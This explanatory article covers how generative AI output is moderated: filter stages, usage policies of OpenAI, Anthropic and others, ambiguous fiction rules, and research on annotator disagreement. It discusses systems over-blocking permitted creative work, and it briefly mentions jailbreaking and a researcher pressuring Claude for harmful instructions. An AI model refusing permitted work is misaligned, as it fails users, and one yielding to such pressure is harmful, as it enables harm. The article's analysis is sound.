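# Content moderation and user safety in generative AI when the rules are unclear

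## How generated content is moderated

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT from OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney, produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. The companies that run these systems (the providers) do not let them produce everything users ask for. Content moderation means deciding which content to allow and acting on the rest by refusing, removing, labelling, warning or banning.

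Providers rely on several kinds of document to moderate generated content. A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, sets out the published rules for what people may do with the system. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and developers use it in training and evaluation. Unpublished internal guidelines set out how staff, contractors and automated systems should apply a policy. Many moderation problems begin when these documents are vague, contradict one another or do not match what the system does.

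### Differences from a social network

Content moderation developed on social networks, where a person writes a post, other people see it, and the platform decides whether it stays. The European non-profit law centre ECNL (2025) describes this as a binary "take down/leave up" model, which platforms can extend with other measures. AI is a different setting, but some of the methods carry over. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk, Dave Willner, who worked on moderation in social media and later in AI, said that current ways of steering models have much in common with content moderation.

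Users write the content on a social network, but a chatbot's content is written by the provider's system in response to a user's request. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 14 text and image tools with those of online communities. Of the 14 tools, 13 had rules about output and 10 had rules about the user's input, mostly with the same prohibitions for both. Providers can also retrain the model that generates the content, an option social networks don't have with their users. Five of the tools mentioned training their models to produce safer output. Even so, 12 of the 14 held the user responsible for the output.

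Most of this content is also private. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) points out that social media connect people to one another, while a person usually talks to a chatbot alone. Nobody else is there to report a bad answer. Social platforms depend heavily on user reports, but Gao and colleagues found only five tools that explained how to report problematic output for reasons other than copyright.

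The same request can produce different results because generation is partly random. An innocent prompt may produce content that the policy forbids on one attempt and acceptable content on the next, so a provider cannot decide a case by judging the request alone. DreamStudio, an image generator, blurred images that its model flagged as inappropriate and told unhappy users to try again with a different prompt.

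Chatbot moderation also has to be fast. A social network can leave a post up while a moderator considers it, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so the decision has to come before or while the answer appears. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that human moderators play no part at the moment of generation. People work earlier, as annotators who label examples as allowed or not allowed, or later, as staff who review an account's activity.

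### One request through the stages

Suppose an adult novelist asks ChatGPT for a scene in which a burglar stabs a homeowner. The novelist wants the scene to show blood and panic, not give instructions. The request is harmless, but it is close to the limits set by rules on violence and gore, and it can be subject to six separate moderation decisions.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Main guiding document |
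|---|---|---|
| Account and age check | An age-prediction program | The provider's rules for under-age users |
| Input filter | A separate program that checks the request | Internal guidelines based on the usage policy |
| Trained model | The model | The model specification |
| Output filter | A separate program that checks the answer | Internal guidelines based on the usage policy |
| Account-level review | Automated monitoring, sometimes staff | The usage policy and internal guidelines |
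| Posting on another site | That site's filters and moderators | That site's own content rules |

ChatGPT's age check comes before any review of the request. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), lists some of the signals that OpenAI uses: the topics a user discusses, the hours and frequency of use, and the age of the account. The system can classify someone as a teenager even if that person gave a date of birth at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users whom the system estimates to be under 18 are automatically moved to a separate teen version, which shows less violence and gore. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) makes this version the default when the system is unsure of a user's age. A novelist with a new account and a book about school life could therefore get a tamer scene because of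 the age estimate, not the scene's content. Adults placed in the teen version can verify their age by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an age-verification company.

A separate program called a filter may then check either the request or the answer. A filter can confuse a stabbing in a novel with a stabbing in a threat because the two share much of their vocabulary. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged more television violence than expected from the programmes' age ratings.

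If the request gets through, the model can write the scene, tone it down, or refuse all or part of the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars extreme gore except in scientific, historical, journalistic, artistic or other contexts "where sensitive content is appropriate". To apply this rule, the model has to judge how much blood makes gore extreme and whether the context is artistic, when the user's word may be the only evidence of a novel. The rule sits at the "system" level of OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions by priority. OpenAI can therefore change it for a particular product or group of users, but the novelist cannot override it by asking.

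Different rules apply when the request changes slightly. If the novelist pastes in a finished scene and asks for a translation or better grammar, OpenAI's document instructs the model to comply even if it would not have written the scene itself, because the user already has the text. Stricter limits apply if the scene recreates a real mass attack. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI announced limits on detail about past attacks, including the weapons and how the attacker got them. These limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, including writing a novel.

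The model may also depart from its specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation.

An output filter then checks the model's text. The same request can pass once and fail later because the model may describe a wound in more detail in a new draft. Providers disclose little about this step. Gao and colleagues found that the guidelines for Firefly, Adobe's image generator, described its output checks only as "available technologies, vendors, or processes".

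Account-level review looks for patterns across many conversations. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and pause the account after multiple such chats. A thriller writer who spends months on murder scenes could produce a similar pattern. The consequences can be more serious than those of a single refusal. Constantin reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Users can sometimes appeal, though most of the appeal routes that Gao and colleagues found covered account restrictions, not blocked requests.

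When a novelist posts a chapter written with ChatGPT on a social media platform, the platform's own rules apply. They may prohibit a scene that ChatGPT produced or allow one that it refused to write. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. The rest relied on their existing moderation policies.

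### Over-blocking and under-blocking

If the rules allow the novelist's scene but some stage blocks it anyway, the error is over-blocking, and each instance is a false positive. Under-blocking is letting through content that the rules forbid, and each instance is a false negative. Whether a decision is an error depends on the rules, not on harm, so blocking harmless content that a provider forbids counts as correct enforcement of a poor rule.

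Adding moderation stages lets less forbidden content through but blocks more allowed content. In a hypothetical system with four automated stages, each wrongly stops 2% of allowed scenes, independently of the others. About 92% of allowed scenes (0.98⁴) then pass all four stages, and about 8% are stopped. If each stage also misses 20% of forbidden content, only 0.16% of it (0.2⁴) gets past all four. Real stages are unlikely to be this independent, because several may be shaped by the same policy and labelled examples, and so tend to make the same mistakes. When they do, fewer allowed scenes are stopped than in this example, but much more forbidden content gets through.

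Errors can be counted this way only when the rules determine whether a decision was correct, and often they do not. Policy ambiguity is wording that careful readers can apply to the same case with different results, and it makes the error rate uncertain. For example, refusing the novelist cannot be classed as a false positive or a correct refusal until someone decides what the exception for artistic contexts covers.

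### Precise rules and open standards

"No images of named candidates" is a precise rule. A filter can apply it by checking for names, and users can predict the result. However, the rule ignores an image's purpose. It blocks a gentle cartoon of a named senator, and it may miss a damaging fake if the prompt describes the senator without using the name. An open standard such as "nothing harmful" covers cases its drafters did not foresee, but whoever applies it has to decide what counts as harm.

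A precise rule can still over-block. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls that Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised images by banning a list of words about the human reproductive system. A prompt containing "cervix" produced no image. The rule was easy to understand and apply, but it would also have blocked a medical illustrator. A large number of refusals does not show that such a rule blocks the right content. Gao and colleagues note that ChatGPT denied more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election, but that figure does not show how many of those images would have misled anyone.

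There are also practical reasons not to rely on open standards. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would still need detailed rules, because "helpful and safe" involves value judgements on which people disagree. Without such rules in writing, the model would make those judgements and the public would have no text to dispute. OpenAI proposes a useful test of whether a rule is worded clearly enough. One reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, with some room for judgement at the margins. OpenAI also compares the specification to a constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases because no drafter can foresee them all.

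Most real policies mix the two forms. The gore rule, for example, joins a prohibition to an open-ended exception. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, included a list of rules that only told the model not to respond with "NSFW (not safe for work) content". That rule is shorter but hardly more precise, because what is acceptable varies between workplaces. The later text makes the novelist more likely to get the scene, and it leaves the model more to interpret.

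### Five ways in which guidelines can be missing

A refusal rarely reveals what went wrong with the guidelines behind it, and outside auditors face the same difficulty as users. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text related to Israel, without any announcement. The data show that behaviour changed. They cannot show whether OpenAI had altered an unpublished rule or the model had departed from a published one. The distinction matters for any remedy, since rewriting a policy does little good if the system was not following it. Clear guidelines can be missing in five ways:

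1. No rule exists. OpenAI's Model Spec had no separate principles for users under 18 until the company OpenAI added them in December 2025.
2. The wording is vague. You.com, one of the tools that Gao and colleagues studied, prohibited "gratuitous violence", which leaves open how much violence a crime novel needs.
3. Two rules conflict. The October 2025 specification from OpenAI allows the model to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but notes that the usage policies prohibit political campaigning.
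4. The working rule is unpublished. OpenAI states that its public specification does not include every internal policy distinction.
5. A published rule is not applied. OpenAI promised parents notifications about dangerous chats, but the testers behind Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received none when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts.

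## What published usage policies say and leave out

A usage policy is a contract as well as a guide. Developers include it in their terms of service or a model's licence so that they can limit or close the account of anyone who breaks it. The policy sets rules for users, not for how the model behaves. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to write something rude with them.

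### Thirty policies in 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Klyman listed every use that each policy prohibited and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had 69 of them in its policy. OpenAI had 46, the AI search company Perplexity had 12, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

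A policy that lists more restrictions is not necessarily stricter. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions concern content that may be illegal anyway, and all 30 policies banned content that breaks the law. Klyman also counted two rules as the same only if their wording was nearly identical, so the total partly reflects differences in vocabulary.

The most common explicit bans were on false information and harassment, each in 26 policies. Only 21 policies named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm. The counts are weak evidence for that, because a general ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material. Most false information is legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it needs a separate rule.

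Developers set different rules on the same subject. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and Inflection, an American one, banned misinformation outright. The Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable falsehoods meant to cause harm. Read literally, only the outright bans cover an invented news story written as a joke. Nine startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, banned political uses such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

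These differences also affect companies that offer other developers' models. Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. A distributor has to either enforce several sets of rules or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model.

Developers disclosed much less about enforcement than about prohibitions. Of the 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten gave some general details of enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Google reported taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

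At least one company has since published more. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but that total doesn't show how many bans depended on a disputed reading of a rule. Anthropic's documents also differ on the threshold for action. The transparency page describes what the company may do if it learns that a user has broken a policy, while the *Usage Policy*, as it stands in late 2026, allows it to act on suspicion alone.

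### Where users have to look

Some users would have struggled to find the rules. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of their 14 tools in September 2024, adding those of Meta AI and xAI in December. They saved 51 web pages and found moderation rules on 44 of them, or about three pages per tool. Only five tools had a separate usage policy. The others put their rules in terms of service, community guidelines or help pages, and only CivitAI, an image-generation site, had all its rules on forbidden content on a single page. Similarly, ten of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey had a standalone policy document.

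Rules spread across pages are harder to interpret because one page may use a key term that another defines. ChatGPT's terms used "content" for both the user's request and the system's answer. Midjourney's definition also included uploads, posts and chat messages, since its users can share images with one another. A Midjourney user could not always tell whether a rule limited what they generated or only what they showed to others.

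Sometimes a single sentence was ambiguous. You.com's ban on "gratuitous violence" went on to list "cruelty, abuse, sex or gore". Grammatically, "gratuitous" could describe only the violence, in which case the rule bans every sex scene, or the whole list, in which case a romance novelist could include a sex scene that serves the story.

The policies also left out much of what a user would need in a dispute. Gao and colleagues found no explanation of why the tools moderated content, beyond general statements about safety and responsible development. Policies for seven tools mentioned automated checks, and policies for five mentioned human review. Policies for five tools linked account penalties specifically to the content users generated, while most reserved the right to restrict accounts for any breach of the terms or for any reason. Except for certain legal violations, the policies did not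 set different responses for different types of breach.

Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts. Twelve held users responsible for the output, so at least seven did so without clearly describing such an appeal. Providers knew that their checks made mistakes, and Claude's help pages acknowledged both false positives and false negatives.

The study covered only tools from US-based companies, and the researchers viewed the pages from US internet addresses. They searched by hand and may have missed some pages, but a page that several researchers could not find is of little use to an ordinary user.

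### Broad rules and free speech

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the terms and policies behind eight models in May and June 2025. They asked whether restrictions on hate speech and disinformation were clear, served a legitimate aim, and went no further than necessary. Their main benchmark was Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations treaty provision that protects freedom of expression.

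No company came close to the full 16 points for its terms and policies. xAI scored 11 and Anthropic seven. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral AI scored four each, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek three each, and Alibaba two. According to the review, the policies were "broad and vague" and rarely connected a restriction to the harm it was supposed to prevent.

The scores do not distinguish vague rules from overly broad ones. A higher score means stronger protection for expression, not clearer wording. A ban on all political satire, for example, would be easy to apply but would still deserve a low score. xAI's lead therefore does not show that two readers would agree more often about its rules. The choice of benchmark is also open to dispute, because the treaty does not bind companies, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that it is uncertain how its standards apply to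 private conversations with a chatbot.

Their argument about predictability is stronger. The models they tested refused fewer controversial requests than those in their 2024 exercise, but the usage policies remained broad and vague. Such wording allows both strict and relaxed enforcement, so users cannot use it to predict what a system will do, and a provider could become stricter again without changing its policy.

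### Sex and violence in fiction

Anthropic has changed the wording of its usage policy, but the policy can still leave a novelist unsure what is allowed. In June 2024, it prohibited users from depicting graphic violence, gratuitous gore or any sexual violence. Taken literally, this barred a graphic stabbing in a crime novel, whatever the scene's purpose. The current policy instead prohibits promoting, trivialising or glorifying these things. A novelist may now depict a brutal murder, but has to consider whether a scene told from a gleeful killer's point of view glorifies it. The new rule is harder to apply, although it blocks fewer legitimate works of fiction.

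The policy treats fiction differently from one subject to the next:

| Subject | What the rule prohibits | Treatment of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Misleading people with false identities | Clearly disclosed fiction, parody and satire are exempt |
| Sexual content about minors | Sexualising anyone under 18 | The ban expressly includes fiction and roleplay |
| Graphic violence | Promoting, trivialising or glorifying it | No mention |
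| Sexual content about adults | Depicting or requesting sex acts, among other things | No mention |

The last row causes the most difficulty. That section's heading refers to "sexually explicit" content, which suggests that a discreet love scene is acceptable. However, the first item under the heading covers any depiction of sexual intercourse, and another covers content "related to" sexual fantasies. Careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence in which a couple spend the night together is allowed, depending on whether they follow the heading or the list. The list also covers requests, so a novelist may break the rule by asking for a love scene, even if the request is refused.

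The two rules can also give different results for the same scene. A war novel might include a rape scene that condemns the crime. The violence rule no longer forbids this, since the scene does not glorify anything, but the sexual content rule forbids it if the scene depicts the act. Users have to comply with both rules, so the stricter one applies, and part of the 2024 ban remains in effect through the sexual content rule.

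Other developers set different limits on sexual content. When Klyman surveyed them in 2024, Meta and Mistral AI prohibited only sexual content related to prostitution or sexual violence. DeepSeek and two American developers, Adept and Together, had broader bans on some kinds of sexual content. A consensual love scene could therefore comply with one company's policy and breach another's.

Anthropic has narrowed its rules on other subjects too. Its blanket ban on campaigning, which Klyman recorded in 2024, ended in September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) explained that the ban had limited legitimate uses of Claude. The current election rules mainly target deception and voter suppression, so a user can ask for an honest campaign speech.

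The current policy also states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule, which confirms that Anthropic's real-time safeguards sometimes stop content the policy allows. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards in their fields, but the policy mentions no similar programme for novelists.

### The rule against cruelty to models

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a new ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is the last item in a list that otherwise deals mainly with harm to people, such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm.

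News reports differed on the penalty. The headline of Kimmins's (2026) Daily Beast article, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, described it as a ban. In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) noted that the available wording did not mention banning anyone and reported that ending the conversation would remain the main response.

The policy doesn't fully support either the headline or the correction. The cruelty rule specifies no penalty, but neither do most of the other prohibitions. A general clause near the start of the policy covers them all and allows Anthropic to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The company can therefore ban someone for cruelty to Claude, but the policy doesn't make a ban automatic. The headline presented a possible penalty as certain, and readers of the correction could wrongly conclude that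 their accounts were safe.

Ending a conversation is a much milder penalty. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in August 2025, to use as a last resort when repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude is not supposed to end a chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic has not published how often the models end conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly they apply these rules.

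The rule's meaning is less certain than the penalty. The policy does not specify how many messages count as "sustained", or whether several short outbursts in separate conversations add up. "Needless" requires a judgement about the user's purpose. Anthropic's announcement gave some guidance. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company intends the rule only for extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". Goa lists the behaviour that the announcement exempts: ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research.

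None of these exemptions appears in the policy itself. The gap matters in cases such as these:

- A novelist asks Claude to play a hostage and spends two hours threatening it in the role of the kidnapper. The announcement protects dark creative themes. Someone who had only the policy would have to decide whether the threats were needless and whether they were directed at the model or at a character.
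- A user insults Claude for an hour to entertain friends. The purpose is easy to discern, so the case seems to fall outside the announcement's description. The insults are still needless in the ordinary sense of the word, so the policy's own wording seems to cover them.
- An independent researcher abuses Claude to see whether pressure makes it produce harmful instructions. The announcement exempts testing from the cruelty rule. A separate rule in the policy prohibits jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, unless Anthropic has authorised it in advance.

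Few users are likely to come close to breaking this rule if Anthropic enforces it as announced. However, the policy is the document users accept, and a moderator or automated system working only from its text could decide differently from one that also has the announcement.

### The case for broad wording

Providers have practical reasons to write broad rules. Nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose system in advance, and a general prohibition lets a company act on new kinds of misuse as soon as they appear. Anthropic expects to revise its policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks", but a revision can take months. Its 2025 update, for example, added a detailed section on cyberattacks after the company had released tools that could act on a user's computer.

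Broad rules also prohibit good uses that nobody foresaw. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model prohibited uses that risk death or injury, including those related to operating "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. Klyman points out that a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have violated it. Anthropic's ban on campaigning had the same weakness. A broad clause is therefore most defensible as a temporary measure that the provider narrows once it knows what the misuse looks like.

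One argument against publishing precise rules is that users who know exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. AI21 Labs had an unusually precise rule against automatically posting its models' output anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. A spammer could comply by posting to many groups of 99. A published exception for fiction would also encourage some people to call their requests fiction. These are real problems, but they apply mainly to numerical thresholds and the signals used to detect violations. Providers can keep those signals secret and still explain what "glorify" means. Honest users need that explanation, and determined evaders can often find the line without it by trial and error.

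Providers that operate in many countries have another reason to write general policies, because no single document can set out every national law. Anthropic's policy prohibits anything that breaks the law where the user is. This keeps the text short but leaves users to find out what the law is, and the law may itself be vague. For example, the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, another Chinese company, prohibited damaging "the honor and interests of the state", wording that Klyman traces to Chinese government rules. A policy can still be precise across countries. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local age of majority.

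Anthropic also writes some of its rules in detail. Its rules on high-risk advice list 11 areas, such as credit, housing and employment, followed by exclusions with examples. A business can tell from these that explaining how investing works needs no expert review, but recommending particular shares to a customer does. The rules on sexual content are four short lines with no definitions, so a novelist gets far less guidance than a business that uses Claude to screen loan applicants.

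Broad wording also protects providers, an advantage they are less likely to mention. Klyman argues that developers choose their restrictions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. If a policy prohibits almost anything that could cause trouble and makes the user liable for the output, the company can treat most harmful results as the user's breach. It can do so even if it enforces the rule inconsistently or the user could not have understood it.

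## Why people and models apply the same rule differently

A moderation rule affects a chatbot only once someone applies it to particular texts. Developers do this on a large scale with annotators, who may be people or models. The annotators' labels and disagreements both shape the product.

### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

To teach a model a rule such as OpenAI's ban on extreme gore, with its exception for artistic contexts, a developer needs many labelled texts close to the limit, such as the novelist's stabbing scene. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) describes how developers train models on these labelled texts. Developers also turn the labels into reward signals. A scoring program gives higher scores to answers like those the annotators approved, and training adjusts the model to score higher. Developers then compare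 the trained model's answers with the labels to measure how well it behaves. An annotator who misreads the gore rule can therefore distort both the model and the test that should catch the mistake.

Developers increasingly give this work to models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) outline several methods in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then judges answers to provide the training reward. Rule-based rewards split a policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and combine the results into a score. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through the written rules before it answers.

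A label such as "not allowed" doesn't show whether the annotator objected to the blood, doubted that the scene came from a novel, or misunderstood the task. The model has to infer the rule from many such labels and may infer the wrong one. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For instance, if few of the training examples came from fiction, a model could learn to avoid describing wounds in detail, even in fiction.

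### Three sources of disagreement

Annotators often give the same text different labels. Oesterling and colleagues trace this to three sources, each with its own remedy:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | An annotator who should label only the chatbot's answer labels the whole conversation | Better instructions, training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity | A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some | A clearer policy |
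| Differing values | Annotators from different backgrounds disagree about what counts as harm | Deliberation about whose views the policy should reflect |

Ambiguity can be hard to distinguish from a difference in values. One principle in Anthropic's constitution favours answers that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this vague wording precise requires deciding whose idea of freedom or equality to adopt. A policy team that clarifies the language may therefore settle a moral dispute without realising it.

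Developers usually resolve disagreement among annotators by majority vote, which hides its source. If six of ten annotators allow the stabbing scene and four do not, the dataset records only "allowed", whatever the reason for the split. That result is sensible if the four misunderstood the task. If they read "extreme" differently from the others, the policy needs rewriting, and another ten annotators might well split the other way. If they have different values, the result depends on whom the company hired.

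Using one model in place of ten people removes the visible disagreement but not the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from law, where an American judge used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". When asked whether installing a trampoline counts, a model gave an unqualified yes and a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A developer who asked only once would get a confident label and no sign that the term was open to dispute.

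*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom the rules leave to annotators, who often have to choose the better of two answers according to a list of principles. If every principle favours the same answer, the annotator has no legitimate choice to make. If principles conflict, the annotator has to decide which matters more. If none favours either answer, the annotator can prefer one for any reason. In the novelist's case, a principle of helpfulness might favour the graphic version of the scene and a principle against gore the milder one, so the label would reflect how the annotator ranked the two principles.

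According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which summarises the work of Buyl and colleagues, the principles conflict or are indifferent in much of the training data. Annotators also disagreed in some cases where all the principles pointed the same way. The paper treats these disagreements as cases of annotators misreading or ignoring the text, which would make them mistakes in Oesterling and colleagues' terms. Rewriting the principles would do little to prevent such mistakes.

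### Working out an annotator's rules from the labels

The obvious way to find the source of a disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. That takes time and money, and the answers may be unreliable, because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. A model's written reasoning has the same weakness. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's working rules from the labels alone:

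1. They build a list of concepts. GPT-4o went through BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and chatbot answers, and listed the words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
2. They detect the concepts in each text. A program compares the meaning of the text with that of each concept and marks the closest matches as present, about ten per text on average. The marks record only what the text mentions, such as a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful.
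3. They fit a simple, readable model to each annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other produces rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions both A and B, or mentions C". Both predict "safe" unless some concept counts against the text.
4. They compare the readable models. Because all of them use the same concepts, a rule that appears in one annotator's model and not in another's shows where the two may differ.

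The researchers first tried this on five model annotators, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts. On texts about drugs and weapons, the readable models correctly predicted 71–83% of the annotators' labels and 90–91% of the labels that came with the dataset. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, they predicted 74–80% of the five annotators' labels. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% accuracy therefore applies to only some of the annotators.

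Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many unsafe texts the method misses. For one of the Qwen annotators, the version with and-or rules identified only 47% of the BeaverTails texts that the annotator had labelled unsafe. The method can show some of the reasons behind an annotator's labels, but it can miss much of what that annotator labels unsafe.

Two other tests give better grounds for trusting the rules that the method does find. In one, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to play an annotator called "Alice", who treated weapons as safe, and another called "Bob", who treated drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference from their labels. In the other, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the readable model had relied on. The annotator's new label matched the readable model's prediction in most cases. But some edits only added a disclaimer, so this was not always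 a clean test of the concepts.

### What 123 people saw in the same conversations

The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Each of 123 annotators rated every conversation, for a total of 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied a reference label. The annotators had to judge only the chatbot's answer, so a polite refusal of a hateful request should count as safe.

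The 483 concepts from BeaverTails did not suit this task, because they could not separate a harmful user from a harmless answer. The researchers made a new list for DICES that included behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They then compared each person's readable model with one fitted to the experts' labels, and found three patterns:

- Some people labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had misunderstood the task.
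- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts accepted this, but the policy did not specify whether deflection was enough.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, because these could encourage the user to continue. Again the experts marked the answers safe, and the policy gave no clear guidance.

Oesterling and colleagues chose the labels for the patterns their method found, and they attributed the dispute about deflection to policy ambiguity. It could also be a dispute about values, since someone might understand the policy perfectly and still believe that a chatbot should challenge a racist remark. The researchers acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why, so a developer would still need to talk to the annotators before choosing a remedy.

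The researchers also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label the reply unsafe, while people from Generation X or older were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled the answer unsafe, possibly because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

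These examples do not show that age or education causes a particular view of safety, and the researchers do not claim that they do. They also warn against using the results to predict what any one person thinks. Estimates for some racial groups were less certain because those groups were smaller. The broader result is more useful to a policy team. Most groups had rules that picked out answers they considered unsafe but the overall majority had labelled safe. A system trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections.

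Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model. These rules can mark a text as unsafe but not as safe, so each addition would catch more of what some group finds harmful but also block more of what everyone else accepts. Adding rules would not help a group that thinks the majority is too strict.

### Measuring agreement

A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is. Imagine two annotators who each mark 5% of texts as unsafe, choosing them at random. They will agree about 90% of the time, because both mark nearly everything safe. Researchers often use Fleiss's kappa to correct for this when several judges sort the same items into categories:

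kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if the judges assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

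A kappa of 0.42 is near the middle of this range. If the judges use "allowed" and "not allowed" equally often, two of them will agree by chance half the time (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). Observed agreement is then 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.71, so two judges agree on about 71% of cases and disagree on the other 29%.

The same kappa corresponds to a different level of observed agreement when one label is rare. If judges mark only 5% of texts as not allowed, chance agreement is 90.5%, and a kappa of 0.42 corresponds to about 94% observed agreement. To interpret kappa, readers therefore need to know how often the judges used each label. They also cannot tell from kappa whether the judges disagreed because of mistakes, ambiguous wording or different values.

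High agreement does not prove that a rule is clear, because judges with the same habits can make the same unstated assumption. Models from one family share biases, so *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking a policy with models from different companies. When those models disagree, a validation tool traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts new wording for a person to review.

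### A stress test of model specifications

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to look for faults in the written rules. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and asked models to write requests in which the two values conflicted. They also produced two variants of each request in which the user clearly favoured one side. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests and identified about 300,000 of them as sufficiently different from one another.

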